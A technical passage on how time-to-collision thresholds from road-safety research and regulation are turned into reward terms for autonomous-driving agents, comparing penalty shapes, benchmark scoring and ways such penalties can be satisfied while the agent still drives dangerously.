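TTC comes from road safety research. Crashes at any one junction are too rare for traffic engineers to judge quickly whether it is dangerous, so they count near misses instead. This requires a definition of a near miss that doesn't depend on the observer. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed a scale that measures danger by the time remaining until collision. Later studies commonly record the lowest TTC that two vehicles reach during an encounter.

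The minimum TTC doesn't show how long the danger lasted. Minderhoud and Bovy (2001), in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment*, introduced two indicators that follow each vehicle along a stretch of road. One adds up the time the vehicle's TTC is below a threshold τ. The other adds up τ − TTC over that time, so it also counts how far the TTC falls below the threshold. With τ = 3 seconds, a car that holds a TTC of 2 seconds for three seconds scores 3 on both indicators. A car that dips to 1 second for half a second scores 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second. The first car is worse on both indicators, even though its minimum TTC is higher. A reward that subtracts a penalty at every time step below τ adds up risk in the same way.

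Researchers still disagree about how closely the number of near misses at a site correlates with the number of crashes there. A time-to-collision threshold taken from near-miss research may therefore identify near misses well without having been tested as a predictor of collisions.

### TTC, headway and distance

Three invented situations show how differently the measures can rank risk:

| Situation | Gap | Agent's speed | Speed of car ahead | Headway | TTC |
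|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close following on a motorway | 15 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.5 s | infinite |
| Approaching a stationary queue | 90 m | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Crawling in a queue | 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 6 s |

The crawling queue looks most dangerous when judged by distance, the motorway when judged by headway, and the approach to the stationary queue when judged by TTC. Vogel (2003), in *A comparison of headway and time to collision as safety indicators*, concluded that headway and TTC are independent, so a designer can't substitute one for the other. A short headway is potentially dangerous because it leaves little time to react if the car ahead brakes, whereas a low TTC means danger is already developing.

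Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC, and it does raise fewer false alarms, but it can detect a risk only once the gap has started to close.

### How much time braking needs

A designer could choose τ by asking how much warning a vehicle needs in order to avoid a crash by braking. Suppose the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, and the agent takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration b. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by ρΔv. Braking then takes Δv/b seconds to bring the closing speed down to zero, at an average closing speed of Δv/2, so the gap shrinks by a further Δv²/(2b). To avoid contact, the agent needs

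d ≥ ρΔv + Δv²/(2b).

Dividing by Δv turns this into a condition on TTC:

TTC ≥ ρ + Δv/(2b).

The required TTC grows with the closing speed, because a vehicle that closes twice as fast needs twice as long to brake. With a reaction time of 1 second and firm braking at 6 m/s², the requirement looks like this, next to what happens if the agent starts to react only when TTC reaches 2 seconds:

| Closing speed | Required TTC | Required gap | Reacting at a TTC of 2 s |
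|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.42 s | 7.1 m | avoids contact by 2.9 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.83 s | 18.3 m | avoids contact by 1.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.67 s | 53.3 m | hits at 12.6 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 3.50 s | 105 m | hits at 23.2 m/s |

A fixed threshold of 2 seconds matches what braking requires only at a closing speed of 12 m/s. It is stricter than necessary at lower speeds and gives the warning too late at higher ones. Raising τ to 4 seconds covers every row of the table, but then the agent has to stay 20 metres away at a closing speed of 5 m/s, where 7 metres would be enough. If a wet road halves the available braking to 3 m/s², the required threshold at 20 m/s rises from 2.67 to 4.33 seconds.

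The formula gives the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision, so a sensible threshold would add a margin to it. Even with a constant margin, a fixed τ would not suit every speed, because the time required varies by about two seconds between the slowest and fastest rows.

### Where published thresholds come from

Researchers have not settled on one cut-off, and they use different values for different purposes. In conflict studies, a traditional choice is 1.5 seconds, which represents a human driver's reaction time. By the formula above, a driver who takes the full 1.5 seconds to react has no time left to brake, so this value marks an encounter that is already serious.

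Emergency braking systems act at about the same point, but for a different reason. According to Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, they typically brake 1 to 2 seconds before the calculated crash, and only if the driver hasn't reacted. The driver can overrule the system because the calculation may be wrong. A late threshold reduces false alarms, which matters less for an agent that does all the driving.

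The draft European rules that Elli and Weast analysed used a TTC threshold of 4 seconds in several places. For example, when an automated vehicle finished changing lanes, a vehicle coming up behind it in the new lane still had to have a TTC of at least 4 seconds, so that its driver would not have to brake hard. Elli and Weast, of Intel, object that a fixed threshold scales badly with speed. An automated car moving at 20 km/h into a lane where traffic travels at 50 km/h would need a gap of 33 metres, about a third of a typical city block. But if the two vehicles travelled at 25 and 24 m/s, 4 metres would be enough, and at equal speeds the rule would require no gap.

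A τ taken from one of these sources was chosen for that source's purpose, which may not suit a driving agent. A threshold of 1.5 seconds, suited to sorting near misses after the fact, gives an agent little reason to slow down early. A threshold of 4 seconds, meant as consideration for other drivers, may stop an agent from merging in dense traffic.

### UN Regulation 157

In Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the time-to-collision threshold varies with closing speed. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a vehicle within its lane and, in newer versions, can change lanes at speeds up to 130 km/h. It came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

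When a slower car cuts in at constant speed, the system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the closing speed. This appears to be the braking formula with b = 6 m/s² and ρ = 0.35 seconds, so it comes out 0.65 seconds below the table's requirement at every closing speed. At 20 m/s, for example, the limit is 2.02 seconds. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and the duty applies only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The system has thus had some time to notice the car already, which may explain why the allowance is so short. The regulation doesn't derive the 0.35 seconds in that paragraph. GRVA's *ALKS* (2020), a record from the UN working party on automated vehicles, lists the terms of the formula among the points still under discussion in February 2020.

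The regulation requires the system to avoid a crash whenever the time-to-collision is above this limit; below it, the system must still try to reduce the harm but is not required to succeed. If a reward function used the same formula as its threshold, the agent would not be penalised until it needed to brake almost immediately at 6 m/s².

For ordinary driving, the regulation uses headway instead of TTC. A car under automated control must stay at least 1.0 second behind the vehicle ahead at 7.2 km/h, and this minimum rises to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. National rules apply above 60 km/h. This fits Vogel's distinction, since the regulation uses headway to limit potential danger and TTC to deal with danger already under way.

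Its rule for lane changes also avoids a fixed TTC. If the system has had a full view of an approaching vehicle and must make it slow down, the other driver must not need to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre. In Elli and Weast's example, where a car at 20 km/h changes lanes ahead of one at 50 km/h, this requires a gap of 15 metres plus a following distance, well below the 33 metres in the draft European rule.

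An annex to the regulation describes two models of a careful human driver, as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The first treats a cut-in as dangerous when TTC is below 2 seconds. Its driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. By a rough calculation, this driver needs a TTC of 2.5 seconds to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 80 km/h, so they would crash if they waited until TTC fell to 2 seconds before reacting.

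The second model varies how hard the driver brakes. For an agent that is neither accelerating nor braking, part of the model reduces to the braking formula with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, applied at two braking rates. Comfortable braking of 4 m/s² gives the TTC at which the driver starts to brake harder than is comfortable, and 6 m/s² gives the TTC at which the driver brakes fully. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, these TTCs are 3.25 and 2.42 seconds. Another part uses the distance needed in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, so the driver also responds to a short gap that isn't closing. At 25 m/s behind a car at the same speed, the driver begins to brake gently when the gap is about 56 metres.

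Alms and colleagues simulated these models across a range of cut-ins, along with one built on the TTC condition and one that keeps a worst-case distance:

| Model | Collisions, up to 60 km/h | Collisions, 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First careful driver (2-second limit) | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Regulation's TTC condition | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Second careful driver (graded) | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Worst-case distance | 5.3% | 10.4% |

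These percentages are shares of a grid of test cases, some of which start with almost no gap, so they don't measure crash rates on real roads. The models also differ in how they react and brake, so the threshold alone may not explain the differences. Still, the two models that respond to gradually shrinking safety distances crashed far less often than the two closest to a last-moment limit. Alms and colleagues remark that even a simple real system could do better than the regulation requires.

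### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The worst-case distance in the last row comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems owned by Intel, proposed in 2017. TTC assumes that the vehicle ahead will carry on as it is. RSS asks whether the agent could still stop behind it if it braked as hard as can reasonably be expected, and if the agent were accelerating at that moment. Elli and Weast give the minimum following distance as

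d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max) ]₊

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, and a_max is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance. The subscript plus means that a negative result is replaced with zero.

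If two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s² (illustrative values), the rear car must stay 25 + 1 + 60.75 − 39.06, or about 48 metres, behind. That is a headway of 1.9 seconds, even though TTC is infinite at any gap because their speeds are equal.

Elli and Weast also try to keep the convenience of TTC by deriving a threshold that depends on both speeds. If the two vehicles brake equally hard and both react instantly, the minimum distance is (v_r² − v_f²)/(2b). Dividing this by the closing speed, v_r − v_f, gives a required TTC of (v_r + v_f)/(2b). With b = 6 m/s², the threshold is 4 seconds when both vehicles travel at about 24 m/s, but only 0.8 seconds at 5 m/s. This formula uses the sum of the speeds where the earlier braking formula uses their difference, because it allows for the possibility that the front vehicle may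 brake to a stop. The two formulas agree when the front vehicle is already stationary.

They then add ρ to the threshold to account for the response time, which isn't enough. If the agent is driving at 25 m/s behind a car at 24 m/s, and ρ is 1 second, the adjusted threshold is 5.1 seconds and permits a gap of 5.1 metres. But if the car ahead brakes at once, the agent covers 25 metres before it starts to brake, and needs a gap of 29 metres even if it doesn't accelerate during the delay. The distance the agent covers during the delay depends on its own speed, which the full RSS formula accounts for but a limit on TTC doesn't capture when the closing speed is small.

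RSS has a formula for sideways distance that matches the one for following distance. It assumes that both vehicles may steer towards each other before correcting. At junctions, RSS requires a vehicle without priority to be able to stop before it enters the other vehicle's lane.

They still require the designer to choose numbers. Elli and Weast warn against assuming the literal worst case, for instance that the car ahead might be a racing car that brakes at 4 g. In the example at 25 m/s, that assumption would raise the minimum distance from 48 to 79 metres. Following distance alone takes four parameters instead of the single threshold τ, but each describes something engineers can measure or regulators can specify, such as how hard ordinary cars brake.

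RSS was designed to check a driving system's plans, which may be one reason it had had little influence on reward design by 2024. In their review that year, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning approach to driving that used it.

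## How does a time-to-collision threshold become part of the reward?

The simplest way to use time-to-collision (TTC) in a reward function is to subtract something at every time step at which it is too low. Abouelazm and colleagues give the general form of such a term:

r_safety = f(TTC) if TTC < τ, and 0 otherwise.

The simulator calculates time-to-collision (TTC) at each step. The designer chooses the threshold τ (often borrowed from road safety research or vehicle rules), the penalty function f, and the penalty's weight relative to the other reward terms. The penalty applies at every step, so its total also depends on the step length. With a penalty of −1 per step, an agent that spends two seconds below τ loses 20 points at ten steps per second but 60 at thirty.

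Unlike an emergency braking system, a trained agent may slow down well before TTC reaches the threshold, because it has learned which actions lead to penalties later in the drive. But the TTC term gives it little reason to keep TTC much above τ. With τ = 4 seconds, the term gives the same reward for a TTC of 4.1 seconds as for one of 10 seconds. The larger margin only helps the agent avoid a penalty if another driver makes a sudden move.

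### The shape of the penalty

Abouelazm and colleagues mention two choices of f, a constant and the inverse of TTC, and consider the inverse more realistic because its penalty grows with the danger. A logarithm is another option. The table compares the three for τ = 4 seconds. The last two columns give the total penalties for an agent that drives towards a stationary car at constant speed, with ten steps a second and no discounting.

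| f(TTC) | TTC 3.9 s | TTC 2 s | TTC 0.3 s | Total if it swerves at 2 s | Total if it never reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −20 | −39 |
| Negative inverse, −1/TTC | −0.26 | −0.5 | −3.33 | −7.1 | −42.5 |
| Logarithm, ln(TTC/τ) | −0.03 | −0.69 | −2.59 | −6.5 | −37.2 |

All three penalties add up to about the same total if the agent drives into the car. If it instead swerves with two seconds to spare, the constant penalty adds up to half of its total for the approach that ends in a crash, while the graded penalties add up to about a sixth of theirs. A constant penalty therefore heavily penalises ordinary manoeuvres, such as coming up behind a slow lorry and changing lanes.

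The constant penalty also jumps from 0 to −1 as TTC crosses the threshold. The inverse penalty jumps only to −0.25, and using 1/τ − 1/TTC instead removes the jump. The logarithmic penalty starts from zero, so it has no jump. A jump makes the reward sensitive to small measurement errors near τ. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 5 m/s, so TTC is 4 seconds, equal to τ. If the measured closing speed is wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, the calculated TTC ranges from 3.6 to 4.4 seconds. Measurement error alone can then switch the constant penalty between 0 and −1, while the logarithmic penalty varies only between 0 and −0.1.

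Below the threshold, the slope, or gradient, of f determines how much a small change in TTC changes the penalty. If the agent brakes slightly and raises TTC from 2 to 2.2 seconds, the logarithmic penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.60 and the inverse penalty from 0.5 to 0.45, while the constant penalty stays at 1. Braking can still reduce the total penalty in the constant case by shortening the time spent below τ, but the agent discovers this only by completing the manoeuvre.

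Close to contact, both functions are so steep that small errors in the gap can change the penalty substantially. At a gap of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, an error of half a metre in either direction can put the inverse penalty anywhere from −2.5 to −5, and the logarithm anywhere from −2.3 to −3.0. Neither function has a lower limit. If a time step happens to fall 0.01 seconds before impact, the inverse gives −100 and the logarithm −6, so the timing of a single step can decide the return of the whole drive. Designers who use the inverse therefore need to set a minimum TTC or a maximum penalty.

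### Why not penalise distance?

A penalty for being within a fixed distance of another car is easier to compute, but it can favour the more dangerous approach. Suppose an agent closes on a slower car and changes lanes when the gap is down to 10 metres. A designer could penalise every moment spent within 20 metres, or every moment with a TTC below 4 seconds:

| Closing speed | Time within 20 m | Time with TTC below 4 s |
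|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2 s | 2 s |
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 3 s |

Under the distance limit, the agent halves its penalty by approaching twice as fast, because it covers the ten penalised metres in half the time. Under the TTC limit, the faster approach increases the penalty, because the penalty begins at 40 metres instead of 20 and the agent takes three seconds to cover the 30 metres before it changes lanes.

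Grading the distance penalty doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that closes twice as fast spends half as long at each distance and so receives half the total penalty. Grading a TTC penalty makes it rise more steeply with closing speed. In this example, the total at the higher speed grows about 2.6-fold with the logarithmic penalty, compared with 1.5-fold with the constant one. The reward still needs a headway or distance term for steady following at a short gap, where TTC is infinite.

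### Four published penalties

In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a constant penalty with an unusually large weight. Their agent drives in CARLA and learns an internal model of how traffic develops. They started from an existing reward that adds the car's forward speed in metres per second at each step and subtracts 200 for a collision, 10 for exceeding 8 m/s, and smaller amounts for leaving the lane and turning sharply. They added a penalty of 200 whenever the TTC to a vehicle ahead is below a threshold, but they don't report the threshold's value.

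Each step below the threshold therefore receives the same penalty as a collision, which cancels the reward from about 25 steps of driving at 8 m/s. The rest of the safety terms are hard to reproduce from the paper. Its main text describes a term with weight 50 as a penalty on TTC to vehicles at the side, but its appendix describes the same term as a limit on jerky steering. The printed TTC formula also takes the sine of a quantity that is already a cosine. If the software does the same, it overstates TTC by 19% when both cars drive straight along the route, so the effective threshold differs from the published τ.

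Tang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the added terms, in three CARLA towns where neither had trained:

| | Town 4 | Town 5 | Town 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the lane, without the terms | 30.9% | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| Leaving the lane, with them | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the drive completed, without | 15.8% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Share of the drive completed, with | 48.7% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
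| Average safe distance, without | 220 m | 123 m | 144 m |
| Average safe distance, with | 91 m | 50 m | 195 m |

The agent with the added terms lasted longer in every town but drove a shorter distance in two of them. Tang and colleagues measure completion in time steps, so slower driving would explain both results. They describe the safety terms as conservative and say that training on human demonstrations offsets this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the TTC penalty because all the added terms changed together. Their settings also list only ten test drives per evaluation.

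Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, use a graded penalty for an agent that follows another car on a highway and controls only its own acceleration:

f(TTC) = (TTC/τ)² − 1 for TTC below τ.

With τ = 4 seconds, this gives −0.05 at a TTC of 3.9 seconds, −0.75 at 2 and −0.99 at 0.3. Like the logarithm, it starts from zero at the threshold, but it never falls below −1. Its weight is therefore easier to interpret, because the designer knows the most it can subtract in one step. However, it flattens out where the danger is greatest. Raising TTC from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds improves the reward by less than 0.02, where the inverse would improve it by 1.67. A separate collision penalty of −50 has to distinguish a crash from a very near miss.

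Kumar and colleagues adapted this reward from their 2025 work on junctions with traffic lights by removing the terms for the lights. They kept the earlier threshold and weights but didn't restate them. The threshold matters here because their agent can't brake harder than 4 m/s². By the braking formula, it needs a TTC of at least 2.5 seconds to stop for a stationary queue at 20 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. With a shorter τ, the penalty would begin only after braking could no longer prevent a crash.

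Their reward also contains a term that peaks when the agent keeps a desired gap, equal to a fixed standing distance plus the agent's speed multiplied by a chosen time T. This term covers steady following, and the choice of T affects traffic flow. In simulated streams where 60% of the cars used T = 1 second and the rest used longer times, the road carried up to 1,773 vehicles an hour. When 60% used 2 seconds and the rest used shorter times, it carried 1,508.

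Zhu and colleagues dispense with the threshold in SceneFactory. Their penalty at each step is

−min(0.10/max(TTC, 0.5 s), 0.35),

where TTC is the shortest to any neighbouring vehicle. This is the inverse with a floor of 0.5 seconds, which prevents it from growing without limit. The floor already holds the penalty to 0.20, so the stated maximum of 0.35 never comes into play. The same is true of the similar term for the road edge, which can't exceed 0.14 although its stated maximum is 0.40.

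To calculate TTC, the simulator covers each car with three circles in a row and solves for the moment when any circle of one car would touch any circle of the other. This works when the cars' paths cross as well as when one car follows the other. At 30 steps a second, an agent driving with a TTC of half a second or less loses 6 points a second, so it loses as much in one second as it would for a collision. At a TTC of 2 seconds, it takes four seconds to build up the same penalty.

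*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no threshold. In its system, a computer beside a junction combines its own laser scans with reports from connected cars and controls those cars together. The reward subtracts 2 × exp(−TTC/3) for each pair of vehicles within a set radius. The penalty for one pair is 1.03 at a TTC of 2 seconds and 0.07 at 10 seconds, and it can't exceed 2. The reward also subtracts 50 for a collision and adds 100 when every connected car gets through.

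When the penalties for all pairs of vehicles are added up, many harmless pairs can outweigh one dangerous pair. Six vehicles form 15 pairs, and if each pair has a harmless TTC of 10 seconds, the total penalty is 1.07, slightly more than for a single pair at 2 seconds. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using only the shortest TTC, but their agent then gets no extra penalty when two cars threaten it at once.

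Yu and colleagues also divide the distance between two vehicles by the absolute value of their relative velocity, so the formula treats separating vehicles as if they were approaching. Two cars 10 metres apart and separating at 10 m/s get a TTC of 1 second and a penalty of 1.43, although they can't collide. If the formula compares only speeds and ignores directions, two cars approaching the same crossing point at equal speeds would have no relative velocity and almost no penalty, although they could collide. In simulations of three Japanese junctions, the system had fewer conflicts than two baseline driving systems, but the ablation tests vary the training method and the network, not the reward terms.

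The relative price of a low TTC varies enormously between these designs:

| Reward | Penalty per step | τ | Collision | Steps at a TTC of 2 s that cost as much as a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | −200 | no figure given | −200 | 1, if τ is above 2 s |
| Kumar and colleagues | (TTC/τ)² − 1, times a weight | from their 2025 work | −50, times a weight | depends on τ and the weights |
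| Yu and colleagues | −2 × exp(−TTC/3) per pair | none | −50 | 49 |
| Zhu and colleagues | −0.10/TTC, at most 0.20 | none | −6 | 120 |

None of the four papers compares its full reward with a version that leaves out only the TTC term. The choice between these shapes therefore rests on reasoning like that above and on each group's tuning.

### A factor instead of a subtraction

One of the penalty factors in *CaRL* depends on TTC. At each step, the simulator projects every road user one second ahead in five 200-millisecond stages, assuming constant speed and using a simple model of how a steered vehicle moves. If the outline of the agent's car overlaps another outline at any stage, the factor drops from 1 to 0.5. This amounts to a constant penalty with τ = 1 second.

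A factor can only reduce reward that the agent would otherwise earn. At ten steps a second, a car driving at 10 m/s on a 1 km route earns 0.1 points per step, so halving its reward for a single step would take away 0.05 points. If the car had just braked to a standstill, it would lose nothing. The reduction therefore lasts for 500 steps (50 seconds) in CARLA and for the rest of the drive in nuPlan.

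At CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the car covers about 228 metres in those 50 seconds. On a 1 km route, it therefore loses about 11 of the 100 available points for one predicted collision. In nuPlan, the factor doesn't reduce the 60-point bonus for avoiding serious infractions, so the car loses about 10 points for a predicted collision halfway along the route. An actual collision at the same place ends the drive, and the car loses about 50 points.

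The factor is 0.5 rather than 0 because an untrained agent constantly breaks soft limits, and a factor of zero would remove all its reward for moving, leaving it nothing to learn from. The one-second threshold is short. By the braking formula, an agent that reacts instantly and brakes at 6 m/s² can avoid a collision with one second's warning only if the closing speed is at most 12 m/s, and background traffic in the CARLA test reaches 22 m/s. Above 12 m/s, the agent has to learn to act before the factor changes.

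### Training on a benchmark's score

A designer can also take the TTC term from the benchmark that will later judge the agent. nuPlan calculates its score for each scene in two parts. Several multipliers cover collisions for which the agent is at fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. These multiply a weighted average of four sub-scores, each between 0 and 100:

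score = multipliers × (5 × route completion + 5 × TTC + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

TTC accounts for 5/16, or 31%, of the average, so an agent that does everything else perfectly but gets nothing for TTC scores 69. The sub-score for avoiding collisions is a multiplier, so an agent that gets nothing for it scores 0.

The Tübingen group's second nuPlan agent, tuned for this score, has an additive reward with the same 5:5:4:2 ratio. With such a sum, a stationary car on a quiet road can earn full marks for TTC, speed and comfort, or 11/16 of the total. nuPlan's own score discourages this with a multiplier for progress.

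The sub-scores show where the tuned agent's higher overall score came from. These are for replayed traffic:

| | Overall | Collisions | TTC | Route completion | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 89.1 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | 93.9 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Human drive, standard controller | 93.5 | 98.8 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
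| Human drive, tracked exactly | 96.4 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The TTC sub-score rose by 1.4 points, which added about 0.4 to the weighted overall score. Comfort has a much smaller weight but rose by 8 points, which added about 1.0. Adding TTC to the reward in the benchmark's own proportions raised the TTC sub-score slightly but didn't improve the collision sub-score, and some of the TTC gain may be due to the doubled training data.

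The last two rows of the table are a reason not to read much into differences of this size. Both use the same recorded human driving, but one tracks it exactly and the other uses the standard controller that turns most nuPlan planners' paths into steering and acceleration. This controller follows the path imperfectly, and its errors alone lower the TTC sub-score by 2.5 points, more than the difference between the two CaRL agents. CaRL outputs steering and acceleration directly, so it doesn't depend on the controller. The human driver scores below 100 even with exact tracking, so a perfect TTC sub-score isn't a realistic description of normal driving.

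The TTC sub-score is even harder to interpret when the surrounding cars react to the agent. The human drive, even when tracked exactly, then scores only 80.8. The recorded driver was responding to the real traffic that day, and the simulated cars move differently.

A planner can also use this kind of score without being trained on it. PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths with different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each one, and follows the path that does best on a measure similar to nuPlan's score. In replayed traffic, it scores 93.3 for TTC, compared with 78.9 for the simple rule-based car-following planner it builds on. The learned planner PLUTO uses the same simulation and scoring to select from its own proposed paths, which raises its TTC sub-score from 92.5 to 94.4 and its overall score from 88.7 to 92.6. Both gains are larger than those from tuning CaRL's reward, though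 the planners differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Selecting a path at driving time lets the planner check the actual situation in front of it, but it has to run the simulations while the car is moving.

### Rewarding a low TTC

Researchers who test driving software sometimes reward a low time-to-collision (TTC) instead of penalising it. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained an agent in a simulator to create dangerous situations for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The agent earned 1/TTC at each step and 100 for a collision. The per-step reward is a form of shaping that guides the agent towards close encounters.

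In one experiment, the agent could change the weather, the time of day, and the position and speed of another car. It learned to fill the scene with dense fog. Apollo could no longer recognise the traffic lights and stopped. Cho and Behl consider this logical, although stopping suddenly in traffic might cause a crash. In a second experiment, the agent could control only the other car's speed along a fixed path, including in reverse. The agent let Apollo come up behind the car and then reversed the car into Apollo.

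The formula has the same weaknesses as the inverse penalty, with the sign changed. A single step at a TTC of 0.01 seconds earns as much as a collision. Cho and Behl also calculate the closing speed as the difference between the two cars' speeds, regardless of direction. Two cars driving towards each other at 10 m/s are closing at 20 m/s, but the formula gives zero, so the agent earns nothing for the approach. In both experiments, the other car started on the opposite side of the junction and drove towards Apollo.

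## How can an agent respect the threshold and still drive dangerously?

A penalty for low time-to-collision (TTC) does not constrain an agent while TTC stays above the threshold τ. Because TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, an agent can keep it above τ at any gap by closing slowly enough. Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate this. Evidence on whether training actually produces such driving is limited.

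### Calculation: closing in at a constant TTC

Suppose τ is 4 seconds and an agent is 40 metres behind a slower car, closing at 10 m/s. Its TTC is exactly 4 seconds, so it pays no penalty. If it now brakes so that its closing speed always equals d/τ, TTC stays at 4 seconds and the gap shrinks as

d(t) = d₀ e^(−t/τ).

The last column assumes that the car ahead is doing 20 m/s:

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Headway |
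|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 s | 14.7 m | 3.7 m/s | 4 s | 0.6 s |
| 8 s | 5.4 m | 1.4 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 s |
| 12 s | 2.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.1 s |

After 12 seconds, the agent is 2 metres behind a car at 72 km/h and has received no penalty. It never had to brake harder than 2.5 m/s², so a comfort term would hardly discourage this approach. A progress term would reward it slightly, because the agent ends up 38 metres further along than if it had kept its distance.

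To hold TTC at a threshold τ, an agent closing at speed Δv has to brake at Δv/τ. If it can brake at 6 m/s² and τ is 4 seconds, it can do this at closing speeds up to 24 m/s. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), nuPlan's score gives full marks for any TTC above 0.95 seconds. An agent can hold TTC at that limit only at closing speeds up to 5.7 m/s, when the gap is about 5 metres. In a faster approach, it must start braking while TTC is still well above the limit.

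### Calculation: tailgating with an infinite TTC

Two cars travel at 30 m/s, 6 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the follower can stay there indefinitely without a penalty. The leader then brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower does the same one second later.

During that second, the gap shrinks to 6 − 3t² metres after t seconds. When the follower starts to brake, 3 metres are left and the cars are closing at 6 m/s. Both cars now brake equally hard, so the closing speed stays the same and the gap closes in another half second. They collide 1.5 seconds after the leader began to brake, with the follower travelling at 27 m/s.

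The leader has been braking for 0.24 seconds when TTC first falls below 4 seconds, and TTC is down to 0.5 seconds when the follower reacts. If the follower had reacted when TTC reached 4 seconds, braking only as hard as the leader, it would still have hit the leader four seconds later, though at just 1.5 m/s.

*A Note on the Security of ITS* (2023) describes the same mechanism in cruise control. It also shows that comparing where two cars would stop can miss a crash. In one example, the leader brakes at 3.3 m/s², while the follower reacts after 5 seconds and then brakes at 20 m/s², far harder than ordinary tyres allow. The follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's, but the cars collide before reaching those points.

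Training can discourage tailgating even if the reward function has no term for it. If cars in the simulator often brake hard, a tailgating agent crashes often and learns to stay back. The agent is more likely to keep tailgating when simulated traffic flows smoothly.

### Remedies for riding and tailgating

A designer could add a headway limit, sum the time spent below τ or the shortfall below it, make τ depend on speed, or use the distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The table applies each option to the two calculations, using the example RSS values given earlier.

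| Remedy | Closing in at a constant TTC | Tailgating at 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Headway of at least 1 s | penalty once the gap is below 27 m | penalty at once |
| Time or shortfall below τ, added up | no penalty | no penalty until the leader brakes |
| τ = 1 s + Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) | no penalty | no penalty until the leader brakes |
| RSS distance | penalty at once (91 m required) | penalty at once (60 m required) |

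The simplest remedy is to add a minimum headway to the reward. Delavari and colleagues describe headway rewards as a way to prevent tailgating, and TTC penalties as a way to mark imminent collisions. In the tailgating example, a headway of 1 second is just enough because it matches the follower's reaction time, but it would be too short if the leader braked harder than the follower. The headway limit adds another weight to tune, and the agent can fall below it through no fault of its own when another car cuts in. The limit also affects traffic flow, as Kumar and colleagues found in simulation.

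Some designers instead use terms based on the gap between vehicles. *LA-RL* (2025) trains a highway agent with TTC rewards for forward and sideways motion that include a distance penalty. *RAPiD* (2026) scores candidate paths with a measure that includes TTC and an extra penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

Minderhoud and Bovy add up the time spent below τ, or the shortfall below it. These sums measure how long and how deep a violation is, but they don't penalize an agent that never goes below τ. They can also rank a long, mild violation as worse than a short, severe one. With τ = 4 seconds, ten seconds at a TTC of 3.5 seconds give a total shortfall of 5, while one second at a TTC of 0.5 seconds gives 3.5. Squaring the shortfall before summing reverses the order, to 2.5 against 12.25, but then a long, mild violation gets very little penalty.

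A speed-dependent τ gives the agent enough time to brake for a car that holds its speed, but it makes the constant-TTC approach worse. The threshold falls towards 1 second as the closing speed drops, so an agent that keeps its TTC at the threshold cuts the gap from 40 metres to 2 metres in 4.8 seconds, and is still closing at 1.7 m/s at that point.

RSS distances deal with both cases because they allow for the car ahead braking, but they reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars spaced 60 metres apart carries about 1,660 vehicles an hour, compared with about 3,090 when the gap is 1 second. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into large gaps, and each cut-in puts the agent below its required distance again.

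### Motion that the projection misses

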